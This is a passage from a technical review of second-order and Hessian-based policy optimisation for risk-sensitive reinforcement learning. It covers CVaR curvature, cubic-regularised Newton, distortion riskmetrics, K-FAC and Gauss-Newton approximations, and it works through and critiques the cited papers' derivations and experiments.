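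If returns have a smooth density, averaging over all possible episodes smooths out the kink. In Lam and Meesena's quantile example, the second derivative of $\mathbb{E}[(Z-x)_+]$ is the density $\varphi(x)$. But the average over a finite batch, even one of a thousand episodes, is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero between the sampled returns and undefined at each of them.

The Hessian with respect to the policy parameters shows what is missing. When the return is differentiable along sample paths and has a smooth density $f_R$, differentiating CVaR twice gives

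$$\nabla^2\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2R \mid R \le q_\alpha\big] - \frac{f_R(q_\alpha)}{\alpha}\operatorname{Cov}\big(\nabla R \mid R = q_\alpha\big).$$

This Hessian has the same form as the entropic one, with a tail average in place of the tilted average, but its covariance is taken only over episodes whose return exactly equals the quantile $q_\alpha$. A batch normally contains at most one such episode, which is too few to estimate a covariance. Software that differentiates the sample CVaR twice returns only the first term and omits, without warning, the covariance term, the source of the downward curvature due to risk aversion.

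When returns take only a few values, there is no density to smooth the objective, and the kink appears in the true objective. In Huang and colleagues' two-armed problem, the objective rises with slope 4 until $\theta = 0.125$ and is flat afterwards. Vijayan and Prashanth's bound does not apply to CVaR because CVaR's distortion function has a corner at $1-\alpha$, so no finite $M_{h''}$ exists. They suggest smooth approximations of the distortion function as future work.

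Replacing the corner of $(t-R)_+$ with a short parabola of width $\varepsilon$ makes the Hessian estimable. The second derivative is $1/\varepsilon$ inside that band and zero outside it, so the estimate depends on the episodes whose returns fall within the band. With 1,000 episodes, standard normal returns and $\alpha = 0.1$, a band of width 0.1 contains about 18 episodes, enough for a rough estimate of curvature in one direction. A band of width 0.01 contains about two. Widening the band reduces the noise but moves the smoothed objective further from the original. The difference is at most $\varepsilon/(8\alpha)$, which is 0.125 for the wider band.

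Yu and colleagues smooth differently, by approximating the return distribution with probabilities on a fixed grid of values. They prove that CVaR is then smooth if the quantile level always falls inside the jump in cumulative probability at one grid point, with some margin. The margin keeps the quantile at the same grid point when the policy changes slightly.

The condition is more restrictive than it looks, because if the parameter space is connected and the probabilities vary continuously, the quantile can move from one grid point to the next only by passing through a policy that violates the condition. The smoothness guarantee therefore covers only families of policies that share the same quantile, but a risk-averse learner usually tries to raise the quantile. Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting $\alpha$ or the grid when the condition fails, which moves the corner to a different set of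 policies.

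## The view that the risk objective's own Hessian should be used

Prashanth L.A., a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, has worked with various co-authors for over a decade on directly estimating the second derivatives of a risk-sensitive objective. Only these derivatives show where a risk measure has added a ridge or a saddle. Estimating all $d^2$ of them from noisy episodes is hard, and the group has tried two methods.

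### Curvature from two simulations

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, maximise expected return subject to a limit on the variance of the return. In their actor-critic algorithms, the critic learns to predict returns and the actor uses the predictions to adjust the policy. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as it does for cost in a constrained MDP.

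The variance is $\mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[R]^2$, so the critic needs two predictions for each state $s$: the expected return $V(s)$ and the expected squared return $U(s)$. The return from $s$ is the immediate reward $r$ plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next state $s'$. Squaring that sum and averaging gives

$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^2 + 2\gamma\,r\,V(s') + \gamma^2\,U(s')\big].$$

Learning $U$ is about as easy as learning $V$, but differentiating $U$ is much harder. The middle term contributes $2\gamma\,r\,\nabla V(s')$, so the gradient of $U$ at the starting state depends on the gradient of $V$ at every state the agent might visit later. The two gradients also weight visited states differently, by $\gamma^t$ for $V$ and $\gamma^{2t}$ for $U$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state reached after ten steps has weight 0.35 in the gradient of $V$ and 0.12 in the gradient of $U$.

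An earlier algorithm by Tamar and colleagues avoids this problem by waiting for the episode to end and applying the likelihood-ratio method to $R^2$. The price is the noise of whole-episode returns. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh keep the critic and treat the Lagrangian $L(\theta)$, which they minimise, as a black box. Each update compares two simulations, one with parameters $\theta$ and one with $\theta^+ = \theta + \beta(\Delta + \hat\Delta)$, where $\beta$ is a small number and $\Delta$ and $\hat\Delta$ are independent vectors of random signs. The estimates are

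$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i} \approx \frac{L(\theta^+) - L(\theta)}{\beta\,\Delta_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j} \approx \frac{L(\theta^+) - L(\theta)}{\beta^2\,\Delta_i\,\hat\Delta_j}.$$

This method, called simultaneous perturbation, moves all the parameters at once. Because the signs are random, the contributions of the other parameters average out to zero. Two simulations are enough for one estimate of the whole matrix, however many parameters the policy has.

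The estimate is extremely noisy, though. For a single parameter with slope 1, curvature 1 and $\beta = 0.2$, the four combinations of signs give curvature estimates of 12, −8, 0 and 0. Their mean is 1, the true curvature, but an agent would have to average about 5,100 pairs of simulations to bring the standard error down to 0.1, even if each simulation returned $L$ exactly. A larger $\beta$ reduces the noise but makes the estimate less local.

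The Newton version of this method is called RS-SPSA-N. A sister method, RS-SF-N, draws the perturbations from a normal distribution and uses slightly different formulas for the same derivatives. (For average reward per step, a simpler setting in which they limit the variance of single-step rewards, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh derive a usable gradient formula and do not need perturbations.)

### Several learning speeds and one real advantage

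The critic, the policy and the multiplier learn simultaneously, but the convergence proof requires them to learn at three different speeds. The critic is fastest, so that each policy update uses predictions that have nearly settled, and the multiplier is slowest. In the Newton versions, a running average of the Hessian estimates moves a little faster than the policy. The experiments used step sizes of $n^{-0.66}$ for the critic, $n^{-0.7}$ for the Hessian, $n^{-0.75}$ for the policy and $1/n$ for the multiplier, where $n$ counts updates. These separate so slowly that at update 500, when training stopped, the policy's step size was still 57% of the critic's, and the separation that the proof relies on had barely begun.

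The case for the Hessian here is that it makes the policy's step size easier to choose. With a step size of $c/n$, the first-order method's error in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ shrinks roughly as $n^{-c\lambda}$. If $c = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, a million updates only reduce the error to about a quarter of its starting value. To get the best possible rate, the first-order method needs $c$ to exceed 1 divided by the smallest curvature at the solution, which nobody knows in advance. The Newton version has no such condition, because dividing by the Hessian makes every direction behave as if its curvature were 1. When $c$ is large enough for the first-order method, both methods reach the same rate, with errors shrinking as $n^{-1/3}$.

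This argument applies only near a solution, with the multiplier held fixed and the critic already accurate. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh say that the full algorithm's convergence rate is difficult to analyze rigorously. They also force the estimated Hessian to be positive definite before inverting it, which guarantees a downhill direction for $L$ but discards the negative eigenvalues that would reveal a saddle. The algorithm's limit points can include unstable ones. They suggest adding noise to the policy to escape these points, but leave the proof to future work.

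The experiments used simulated traffic lights in a two-by-two grid of junctions. Even with only 20 vehicles per lane, this small network has about $10^{32}$ states. Each algorithm trained for 500 iterations of 150 steps and then ran 50 test simulations with its policy frozen. The risk-averse versions had a higher average cost than their risk-neutral counterparts but a clearly lower variance, the tradeoff they were designed to make. The plots compare each risk-averse algorithm with its own risk-neutral version, for example RS-SPSA-N with SPSA-N, so they measure the effect of risk aversion and give little evidence about the effect of the Hessian.

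### A Hessian without perturbations

The second approach returns to the likelihood-ratio method. Maniyar, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *A Cubic-regularized Policy Newton Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to the ordinary, risk-neutral objective. Differentiating $\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla\log P(\tau;\theta)]$ once more gives

$$\nabla^2 J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R\,\big(\nabla^2\log P + \nabla\log P\,\nabla\log P^\top\big)\Big].$$

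The unknown transition probabilities drop out again, so the agent can estimate the Hessian from the same episodes as the gradient. In the two-action example of the previous section, with $p$ itself as the parameter, the two terms for the better action are $-1/p^2$ and $+1/p^2$. They cancel, as they should, because the mean return is linear in $p$.

The Hessian estimate is still noisy because the outer product multiplies two sums over the whole episode, so its possible size grows with the square of the episode length. For episodes of 100 steps, with first and second log-probability derivatives bounded by 1, one episode can contribute up to 100 times its return to the gradient estimate and up to 10,100 times its return to the Hessian estimate.

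Maniyar and colleagues use both estimates in a cubic-regularised step, since a plain Newton step can jump to a saddle or far outside the region where its quadratic model holds. With a single parameter, a positive slope $g$, curvature $H$ and cubic penalty $\alpha$ (here a penalty, no longer a CVaR level), the step has a simple formula:

$$s = \frac{H + \sqrt{H^2 + 2\alpha g}}{\alpha}.$$

Setting $H = 0$ gives a first-order step of length $\sqrt{2g/\alpha}$. The Hessian lengthens the step where the slope is increasing and shortens it where the slope is decreasing, and with several parameters it also changes the step's direction. Maniyar and colleagues prove that two versions of the algorithm reach a second-order stationary point. One solves the cubic problem exactly, while the other approximates the solution by gradient descent, which is practical for larger policies.

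### What the distortion function adds

Pachal and colleagues carry this method over to distortion riskmetrics. The risk-neutral formula is not enough, because the weight of an episode now depends on its rank among all the others. They work with the return's distribution function $F(x)$. Its derivatives also have likelihood-ratio formulas, in which the return gives way to an indicator that is 1 when $R \le x$ and 0 otherwise. The objective depends on $\theta$ only through $h(1-F(x))$, so the chain rule gives

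$$\nabla\rho_h = -\int h'(1-F)\,\nabla F\,dx,$$

and a second differentiation gives their Hessian theorem:

$$\nabla^2\rho_h = \int h''(1-F)\,\nabla F\,\nabla F^\top dx \;-\; \int h'(1-F)\,\nabla^2F\,dx.$$

The second integral is a reweighted version of the ordinary policy Hessian. The first is an additional term that comes entirely from the curvature of the distortion function $h$. If $h$ is a straight line, $h''$ is zero and so is this term. If $h$ is convex, which means risk aversion when the random quantity is a return, the term can only add upward curvature, and it corresponds to the extra term that the variance penalty produced earlier. If $h$ is concave, which means risk seeking, the term adds downward curvature.

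In the two-action example, where $p$ is the probability of the better action, the objective is $h(p)$ and its curvature is $h''(p)$. For the risk-averse $h(t) = t^6$, the objective is nearly flat at $p = 0.2$, with a slope of 0.0019 and an upward curvature of 0.048. With $\alpha = 1$, a first-order step has length 0.06 and the cubic step has length 0.13, so using the Hessian doubles the step. But a proof requires the penalty $\alpha$ to be at least as large as the largest third derivative, which is 120 here, and at that value the Hessian lengthens the step by only 7%.

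To estimate the Hessian, the agent sorts $b$ episodes from worst to best. Between two neighbouring returns the estimated $F$ is constant, so the integrals turn into sums. Write $\ell_{(j)}$ for the log-probability of the actions in the $j$-th worst episode and $S_i$ for the sum of $\nabla\ell_{(1)}$ to $\nabla\ell_{(i)}$. Apart from a correction above the best return, the estimate is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{b-1}\big(R_{(i+1)}-R_{(i)}\big)\Big[\tfrac{1}{b^2}\,h''\big(1-\tfrac ib\big)\,S_iS_i^\top - \tfrac1b\,h'\big(1-\tfrac ib\big)\sum_{j\le i}\big(\nabla^2\ell_{(j)}+\nabla\ell_{(j)}\nabla\ell_{(j)}^\top\big)\Big].$$

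Sorting takes little compute, but strong risk aversion concentrates the estimate on few episodes. For $h(t) = t^6$, half of the total weight in $h''$ falls on the worst 13% of ranks, or 26 of 200 episodes. The gaps between neighbouring returns also tend to be widest at those ranks.

### Which risk measures qualify

The convergence proof requires the first three derivatives of $h$ to be bounded, so it does not cover the two tail measures that practitioners know best. The distortion function of CVaR has a corner, and that of value at risk (a single quantile of the return) has a jump. The requirement also rules out several less common measures whose distortion functions have corners, and the proportional hazard transform $t^a$ with $a < 1$, which is vertical at zero.

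Pachal and colleagues list five measures as meeting the condition: the mean, the exponential distortion $1-e^{-at}$, the dual power $1-(1-t)^a$, the Gini deviation $t - t^2$ and the Wang transform. The Wang transform does not meet it. Its distortion function is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(t)-\lambda)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The slope of this function is $e^{\lambda z - \lambda^2/2}$ with $z = \Phi^{-1}(t)$, and it goes to infinity as $t$ approaches 1. The dual power meets the condition only if $a$ is 1, 2, or at least 3, because its third derivative is otherwise unbounded.

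The error about the Wang transform matters because the transform was the only risk-averse measure on the list. The exponential, dual power and Gini distortions are concave, so a learner that maximises them over returns seeks risk. The theorem can still apply to risk-averse measures, because the convex functions $t^2$ and $t^6$ satisfy its condition and the proof does not depend on the sign of $h''$.

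### Where the exponent 3.5 comes from

Pachal and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches an approximate second-order stationary point after a number of episodes proportional to $\epsilon^{-3.5}$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance on the gradient's size. This total is the number of iterations multiplied by the number of episodes per iteration.

The number of iterations grows as $\epsilon^{-1.5}$, the rate that *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* (2025) also gives for cubic-regularised Newton methods. Here $L$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. If the gradient is still larger than $\epsilon$ after a step, the step must have been at least about $\sqrt{\epsilon/L}$ long, because the quadratic model is accurate enough over a shorter step to bring the gradient below $\epsilon$. A step of length $|s|$ raises the objective by at least about $L|s|^3$, so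 each such step gains at least about $\epsilon^{1.5}/\sqrt L$. The objective's total increase is limited, so dividing that limit by the gain per step bounds the number of steps.

Each gradient estimate must be accurate to about $\epsilon$, which takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ episodes because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of episodes. The Hessian estimate can be much rougher because it is multiplied by a step of length about $\sqrt\epsilon$. An error of $\sqrt\epsilon$ is therefore tolerable, and about $\epsilon^{-1}$ episodes are enough. Over a run of about $\epsilon^{-1.5}$ steps, the gradient estimates use $\epsilon^{-1.5}\times\epsilon^{-2} = \epsilon^{-3.5}$ episodes and the Hessian estimates use $\epsilon^{-2.5}$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, leaving out constants, that is ten million episodes for gradients and a hundred thousand for Hessians, so estimating the Hessians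 adds only about 1% to the number of episodes.

Pachal and colleagues compare this rate with five others. REINFORCE is the basic likelihood-ratio policy gradient. HAPG, by Shen and colleagues, uses second derivatives only to reduce noise in the gradient. Yang, Zheng and Pan analysed how policy gradients find second-order points.

| Method | Objective | Rate as printed | Stationary point reached |
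|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Mean | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | First-order |
| HAPG | Mean | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | First-order |
| Yang, Zheng and Pan | Mean | $\epsilon^{-4.5}$ | Second-order |
| Maniyar and colleagues | Mean | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | Second-order |
| Vijayan and Prashanth | DRM | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | First-order |
| Pachal and colleagues | DRM | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | Second-order |

The last two rows use different measures, so they don't show that the Hessian makes risk-sensitive learning far slower. The $\epsilon^{-2}$ figure cannot be the number of episodes under the same definition of $\epsilon$, since estimating a single gradient to within $\epsilon$ already takes about that many. Gradient ascent needs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ such estimates, for a total of about $\epsilon^{-4}$ episodes, the same as REINFORCE. The printed figure most likely counts iterations, or applies the tolerance to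 the squared gradient. Measured the same way, the second-order method has the better rate, by a factor of ten at $\epsilon = 0.01$, and a stronger guarantee.

The theorem's constants, however, are very large. With the episode figures used earlier (100 steps, returns between −10 and 10, derivative bounds of 1) and the dual power with $a = 2$, guaranteeing an average gradient norm of at most 1 requires about four trillion episodes for each gradient estimate. Replacing the dual power with the risk-averse $t^6$ multiplies that by 35. The experiments used 200 episodes. The theorem shows how the required number of episodes scales, but it guarantees nothing about training runs of realistic size.

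### A shortcut in the estimator

The experiments do not use the full estimator either. Pachal and colleagues drop every term that pairs one episode's return with another episode's log-probability gradient, on the grounds that such terms average to zero. What remains of the gradient estimate is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m R_{(i)}\,h'\big(1-\tfrac im\big)\,\nabla\ell_{(i)}.$$

Sorting the episodes makes them dependent, since the fourth-worst return cannot be lower than the third-worst. The cross terms therefore need not average to zero, as they would for independent episodes. Unless $h$ is a straight line, the shortened formula generally estimates something other than the gradient of the riskmetric.

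In the two-action example, the Gini deviation is $p(1-p)$, with slope $1-2p$, so a learner that maximises it should end up at $p = 1/2$ and pick the worse action half the time. With many episodes, the shortened formula instead gives a slope of $1-p$, so the learner ends up always picking the better action. Subtracting 1 from both returns leaves the Gini deviation unchanged but changes the shortened formula's slope to $-p$, so the learner ends up always picking the worse action.

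Returns on the cliff-walk task below are all negative, so the formula as printed would favour the worst episodes. But the reported policies improved, so the code probably differs from the printed formula, perhaps by subtracting a baseline from the returns. In any case, the convergence theorem covers the full estimator, not the shortened one.

### The experiments reward risk

Cliff walk is the grid task that Huang and colleagues also used. A fall brings a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start. During training, the agents also received a penalty for distance from the goal, which Pachal and colleagues left out of the reported returns. The results come from ten training runs per method.

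| Objective | Update | Mean return ± standard deviation | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | First-order | −16.2 ± 0.5 | −22 | −16 |
| Mean | Cubic Newton | −16.0 ± 0.9 | −24 | −16 |
| Gini deviation | First-order | −14.1 ± 5.4 | −123 | −12 |
| Gini deviation | Cubic Newton | −13.6 ± 4.9 | −123 | −12 |

Replacing the mean with the Gini deviation lowers the Newton method's worst return from −24 to −123. Pachal and colleagues themselves call the resulting policies risk-seeking, so the experiments do not test risk-averse training. They also do not test the most distinctive part of the Hessian theorem in its risk-averse form, because $h''$ is −2 for both distortions tested, and the new term curves the objective downward instead of upward.

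The first-order and second-order Gini rows differ by 0.5, about a tenth of either standard deviation. A fall can lower a return from −12 to −123, so one extra fall in 220 episodes would account for the difference. Pachal and colleagues conclude from plots of the return distributions that the second-order methods find the best route more often. However, they removed very rare returns from those plots, which on this task means they removed the falls.

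The rows for the mean are more informative about curvature. Both methods that maximise the mean settled on the long route, which earns −16, and ended with a lower mean than the two that maximise dispersion. A policy that walks the short route without random moves earns −12. Using the Hessian did not move the learner off the long route. A second-order guarantee does not rule out this outcome, because a poor local maximum satisfies it.

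The Gini runs also did not come close to maximising the Gini deviation. For any distribution, this measure is at most the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt3$, so it is at most 2.8 for the Newton row. A policy that fell off the cliff in half of its episodes would have a Gini deviation of about 28. The gains on cliff walk seem to come from weighting good episodes more heavily, and Pachal and colleagues explain their results on the next task the same way.

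That task is Humanoid, in which the policy controls a simulated two-legged robot. The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 27,600 weights. Its full Hessian would have about 760 million entries, so the algorithm computes only products of the Hessian with vectors. After 100 iterations, the mean return was 103.0 (standard deviation 20.6) for the risk-neutral Newton method, 114.4 (21.1) for the dual power and 124.8 (24.7) for the Gini deviation.

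Pachal and colleagues also score the policies by the riskmetrics. Training on the dual power raised its value from 114.3 to 126.0, and they infer that the mean is no substitute for the riskmetric as an objective. The dual power with $a = 2$ is the mean plus the Gini deviation, and a higher mean accounts for 11.4 of the 11.7 gain, while a larger Gini deviation accounts for 0.3. Nearly all of the improvement is therefore in the quantity that the risk-neutral method was supposed to maximise, which suggests that this method had not finished learning. The robot earns about 5 points for each step it stays upright, so it falls after a couple of dozen steps under all of these policies.

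Pachal and colleagues compared their second-order method with a first-order method that used the same cubic penalty and distortions. The comparison is fair because the methods differ only in whether they use second derivatives. They found no significant difference on cart-pole with a linear policy, but on Humanoid the second-order method was ahead early in training. They suggest that the advantage may grow with larger networks, which have more saddle points, but they have not tested this.

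The size of the penalty may explain the small differences. On Humanoid, $\alpha$ was set to 100,000 because this gave the most stable learning. With that value and a slope of 1 in the one-parameter formula, a curvature of −45 shortens the step by only about 10%, and a curvature of −1 changes it by about 0.2%. The Newton method therefore took almost the same steps as the first-order one unless the curvature was very large compared with the slope.

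## Cheaper approximations of the curvature matrix

A policy network with 60 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 2 outputs has about 8,200 parameters. Its full curvature matrix has about 67 million entries, and solving directly for a Newton step takes on the order of 550 billion operations. A Kronecker-factored approximation stores about 20,000 numbers. Other approximations save as much or more, but each omits some curvature information. In risk-averse learning, it matters whether the omitted information is the part that depends on risk.

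### Products instead of a matrix

A Newton step $s$ solves the linear system $-Hs = g$. Some solvers never need $H$ itself, only its product with vectors $v$ that they choose. This Hessian-vector product is the gradient of a single number:

$$Hv = \nabla\big(g(\theta)^\top v\big), \qquad v \text{ held fixed}.$$

Automatic differentiation computes it for about the price of a few ordinary gradients, and the result has $d$ entries instead of $d^2$.

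When training a policy, the agent estimates $g$ from sampled episodes. Differentiating that estimate again misses part of the Hessian, because a change in $\theta$ also changes which episodes are likely. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient with Second-Order Information* (2022) includes the missing part, the outer-product term of the likelihood-ratio Hessian, in its estimator. Multiplying that term by $v$ still takes only vector operations.

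The conjugate gradient method solves the system with one matrix-vector product per iteration, and each new search direction preserves the progress made along the previous ones. On the two-parameter ridge from the background section, it finishes in two iterations. For any matrix with condition number 100, the standard bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error (in a norm weighted by the matrix) within 27 iterations, while gradient ascent needed 231 steps for a similar reduction. But the method assumes that the objective curves downward in every direction. Where it curves upward, the iteration can break down or move toward a saddle point. The usual remedies are to subtract a multiple of the identity from $H$, to stop at the first direction of upward curvature, or to replace $H$ with a matrix whose sign is known.

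Matrix-vector products reduce memory and arithmetic, but not the number of episodes needed. With 200 episodes, the outer-product part of the estimated Hessian is a sum of 200 rank-one matrices, so it is zero along at least 7,994 of the network's 8,194 independent directions, regardless of the true curvature there.

*A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* also uses Hessian-vector products to reduce the number of episodes it needs. At each update, the algorithm adds an estimate of the gradient's change to the previous gradient estimate instead of estimating the gradient from scratch. The change equals the average Hessian along the last step multiplied by that step. To estimate this change, the algorithm picks a random point on the segment between the old and new parameters, runs episodes there, and computes one Hessian-vector product. Earlier methods instead reweighted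 episodes from one policy to represent another, using weights that can grow exponentially with the distance between the two policies.

This lowers the number of episodes from about $\epsilon^{-3.5}$, the rate of Maniyar and colleagues, to $\epsilon^{-3}$, which is a tenfold reduction at $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants. But first-order methods with variance reduction also reach $\epsilon^{-3}$, so the advantages of using the Hessian are fewer updates (about 1,000 instead of 10,000 at the same tolerance) and a guarantee of second-order stationarity.

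The algorithm also improves the Hessian estimator by dropping the terms that pair the reward at step $k$ with actions taken after step $k$. Those actions cannot affect that reward, so the terms average to zero and only add noise. Without them, the worst-case size of the estimate no longer depends on episode length. For 1,000-step episodes with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards and derivative bounds of 1, the worst-case size falls from about 100,000 to 2,000. The only experiment was on CartPole, a small pole-balancing task, where the algorithm earned higher and steadier returns than the older cubic method with the same number of samples.

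### Kronecker factors

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) approximates the Fisher matrix one layer at a time. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the derivative of $\log\pi$ with respect to the layer's output. The derivative with respect to $W$ is then $\delta a^\top$, and the layer's block of the Fisher matrix is

$$F_W = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big] = A \otimes G.$$

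The Kronecker product $A \otimes G$ replaces each entry of $A$ with that entry times the whole matrix $G$. Its inverse is $A^{-1} \otimes G^{-1}$, so the natural-gradient update needs only the two small inverses:

$$\Delta W = \eta\,G^{-1}\,(\nabla_W J)\,A^{-1}.$$

In the example network, the block for the second hidden layer has 17 million entries, while its two factors have 8,321 in total. Inverting all the factors takes roughly 1.3 million operations, about 420,000 times fewer than inverting the full matrix.

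K-FAC ignores all interaction between layers. Within a layer, it also ignores any correlation between the size of the inputs $a$ and the size of the derivatives $\delta$, which could matter for rare dangerous states. For example, $a^2$ and $\delta^2$ for a single weight might both be 100 in 1% of time steps, such as those near a cliff edge, and both be 1 otherwise. The true average of $a^2\delta^2$ is then about 101, but the product of the two averages is about 4, so the update to that weight is about 25 times too large.

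*Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation* (Wu, Mansimov and colleagues, 2017) applies K-FAC with a trust region to both the policy and the critic. Its method, ACKTR, learned Atari games and continuous control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, including some from raw pixels, which shows that the approximation works for deep networks. But even a perfect approximation would only recover $F$, which depends on neither the reward nor the risk measure.

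### Gauss-Newton: keeping the part with a known sign

Gauss-Newton methods bring the reward back in. They start from the Hessian of the objective and drop the terms that are hard to estimate or that may have the wrong sign. Furmston and Lever (2015), in *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes*, write the Hessian of expected return as $H_1 + H_2 + H_{12} + H_{12}^\top$, with

$$H_1 = \mathbb{E}\big[Q\,\nabla\log\pi\,\nabla\log\pi^\top\big],\quad H_2 = \mathbb{E}\big[Q\,\nabla^2\log\pi\big],\quad H_{12} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi\,\nabla Q^\top\big].$$

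Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the averages weight states and actions by their discounted visits. $H_{12}$ is the difficult term because $\nabla Q$ depends on everything the policy does later.

One approximation drops $H_{12}$ and keeps $H_1 + H_2$, which can still have eigenvalues of either sign. A second keeps only $H_2$. If rewards are non-negative and $\log\pi$ is concave in the parameters, as it is for a softmax policy with linear features, $H_2$ is negative semidefinite everywhere. The step $-H_2^{-1}\nabla J$ then always points uphill when $H_2$ is invertible. Near a maximum, the second method converges with any fixed step size between 0 and 2, so the step size can be chosen without knowing the curvature.

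The condition on rewards is easy to overlook. Return to the two-action example with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and $p = 0.2$, and maximise the mean. Adding a constant to both returns changes neither the gradient nor the Hessian, but it changes $H_2$:

| Returns of the two actions | Newton step in θ | Natural gradient | Step from $H_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −1.7 | 1 | 5 |
| 11 and 10 | −1.7 | 1 | 0.1 |
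| 0 and −1 | −1.7 | 1 | −1.25 |

Positive steps favour the better action. Newton's method steps in the wrong direction because the objective curves upward at this point. The second Gauss-Newton method raises $p$ to 0.97 in one step in the first row, barely changes it in the second, and lowers it in the third. In this example $H_2$ is $F$ multiplied by minus the mean return, so the method takes a natural gradient step whose length depends on where the reward scale has its zero.

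Dropping $H_{12}$ is safest when changing a single parameter never raises one state's value while lowering another's, a property that Furmston and Lever call value consistency. In their hallway maze, the policy cannot distinguish three states, but the best move is the same in all three. At a distance of 0.003 from the optimum, the retained part of the Hessian was about 600 times as large as the discarded part. In a second maze, two of the indistinguishable states require a move up and the third a move down, and the discarded part was larger than the retained part at the optimum.

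Their cart-pole experiment used 100 features, ten episodes per update and 50 runs. Both Gauss-Newton methods learned faster and reached better policies than steepest ascent and two versions of the natural gradient, and a step size of 1 worked without tuning. The results on a simulated three-link robot arm are mixed. With a line search to choose each step size, steepest ascent took 3,684 iterations on average, the second Gauss-Newton method 310 and the natural gradient 203, although the Gauss-Newton method earned more reward. With a fixed step size of 30, the Gauss-Newton method took about 50 seconds to match the performance that expectation maximisation reached in 300. Expectation maximisation takes nearly the same direction but has no tunable step size. The natural gradient reached about 15% of the Gauss-Newton method's performance. The step-size guarantee does not explain the Gauss-Newton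 method's success here, because 30 is far above 2.

### Deterministic policies and the chemical reactor

A deterministic policy $a = \pi_\theta(s)$ has no action probabilities to differentiate. Kordabad and colleagues proposed an approximate Hessian $M_1 + M_2$ for this case in 2022. $M_1$ multiplies the policy's second derivatives by $\nabla_a Q$, the slope of the return with respect to the action, and

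$$M_2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi^\top\,\nabla_a^2Q\,\nabla_\theta\pi\big].$$

Brandner, Gros and Lucia (2025) drop $M_1$ in *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control*. At an optimal policy, no small change of action improves $Q$, so $\nabla_a Q$ is zero in every state and $M_1$ vanishes. If the policy class contains the optimal policy, $M_2$ therefore approaches the true Hessian as the policy nears the optimum, and convergence is superlinear.

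The test case has one parameter, whose best value is 0.767. With $M_2$ alone, the parameter moves from 0.6 to 0.81 in the first step and to 0.770 in the second. With $M_1$ included as well, the first step moves it to 0.93. $M_2$ alone also has the correct sign over the whole plotted range, unlike the approximation that includes $M_1$.

$M_2$ reduces computation most for model predictive control, in which the policy is itself an optimisation problem. At every time step, the controller predicts the system's future, finds the best sequence of actions and carries out the first one. Second derivatives of such a policy require third derivatives of the inner problem, which $M_2$ avoids. Because noise is still a danger, Brandner and colleagues average the matrix over successive updates and never take a longer step than Adam would.

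They tuned controllers with 2, 13 and 33 parameters for a simulated chemical reactor. In the two-parameter case, the objective started at −91.49. The Gauss-Newton method raised it to −66.86 after 5,000 episodes, slightly better than the −66.99 Adam reached after 10,000. Each Gauss-Newton iteration took about twice as long, so the two methods needed roughly the same computing time to reach these values. A neural-network policy reached only −167.90 after 10,000 episodes.

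The second-order methods showed their clearest advantage over Adam when Brandner and colleagues rescaled one parameter to make the problem badly conditioned. Adam then failed from three of five starting points, while both second-order methods succeeded from all five. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold also prevented the failures, but made learning much slower. All these runs used exact derivatives of $Q$ from a differentiable simulator, and an agent that must learn $Q$ from data would do worse. The controllers were penalized for violating the reactor's limits but still violated them slightly. Brandner and colleagues leave constrained MDPs to future work.

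### A critic that stands still

*Second-Order Actor-Critic Methods for Discounted MDPs via Policy Hessian Decomposition* (Manivannan and Venkataraman, May 2026) applies Furmston and Lever's two approximations to actor-critic learning and computes them with Hessian-vector products. It also gives a new reason for dropping $H_{12}$. The critic learns faster than the policy, so one can treat the critic's estimate of $Q$ as fixed during a policy update, which makes $\nabla Q$ zero.

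This reasoning is weak, and value consistency remains the better justification. A critic that tracks the policy closely has to change whenever the policy does, so the better it tracks, the closer its derivative is to the true $\nabla Q$. Freezing the critic drops $H_{12}$ from the computation, but the term is still part of the objective.

Manivannan and Venkataraman ran five random seeds on each of four tasks. With linear softmax policies on CartPole and LunarLander, the $H_2$ version learned fastest, followed by the $H_1 + H_2$ version, the natural gradient and plain policy gradient. The differences were smaller with neural networks. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm, the $H_2$ version was faster but more variable. On Humanoid, the natural gradient and the $H_1 + H_2$ version were steadier, while the $H_2$ version reached a somewhat higher final return. Reacher's rewards are all negative, which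 reverses the sign of $H_2$ for a log-concave policy. They filter out updates with the wrong curvature and add damping, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from $H_2$ itself.

### Diagonals and remembered gradients

The approximation that takes the least computation and memory keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian $H$, one number per parameter. One way to estimate the diagonal is to draw a vector $z$ of random signs and multiply $z$ by $Hz$ entry by entry, which gives the diagonal on average.

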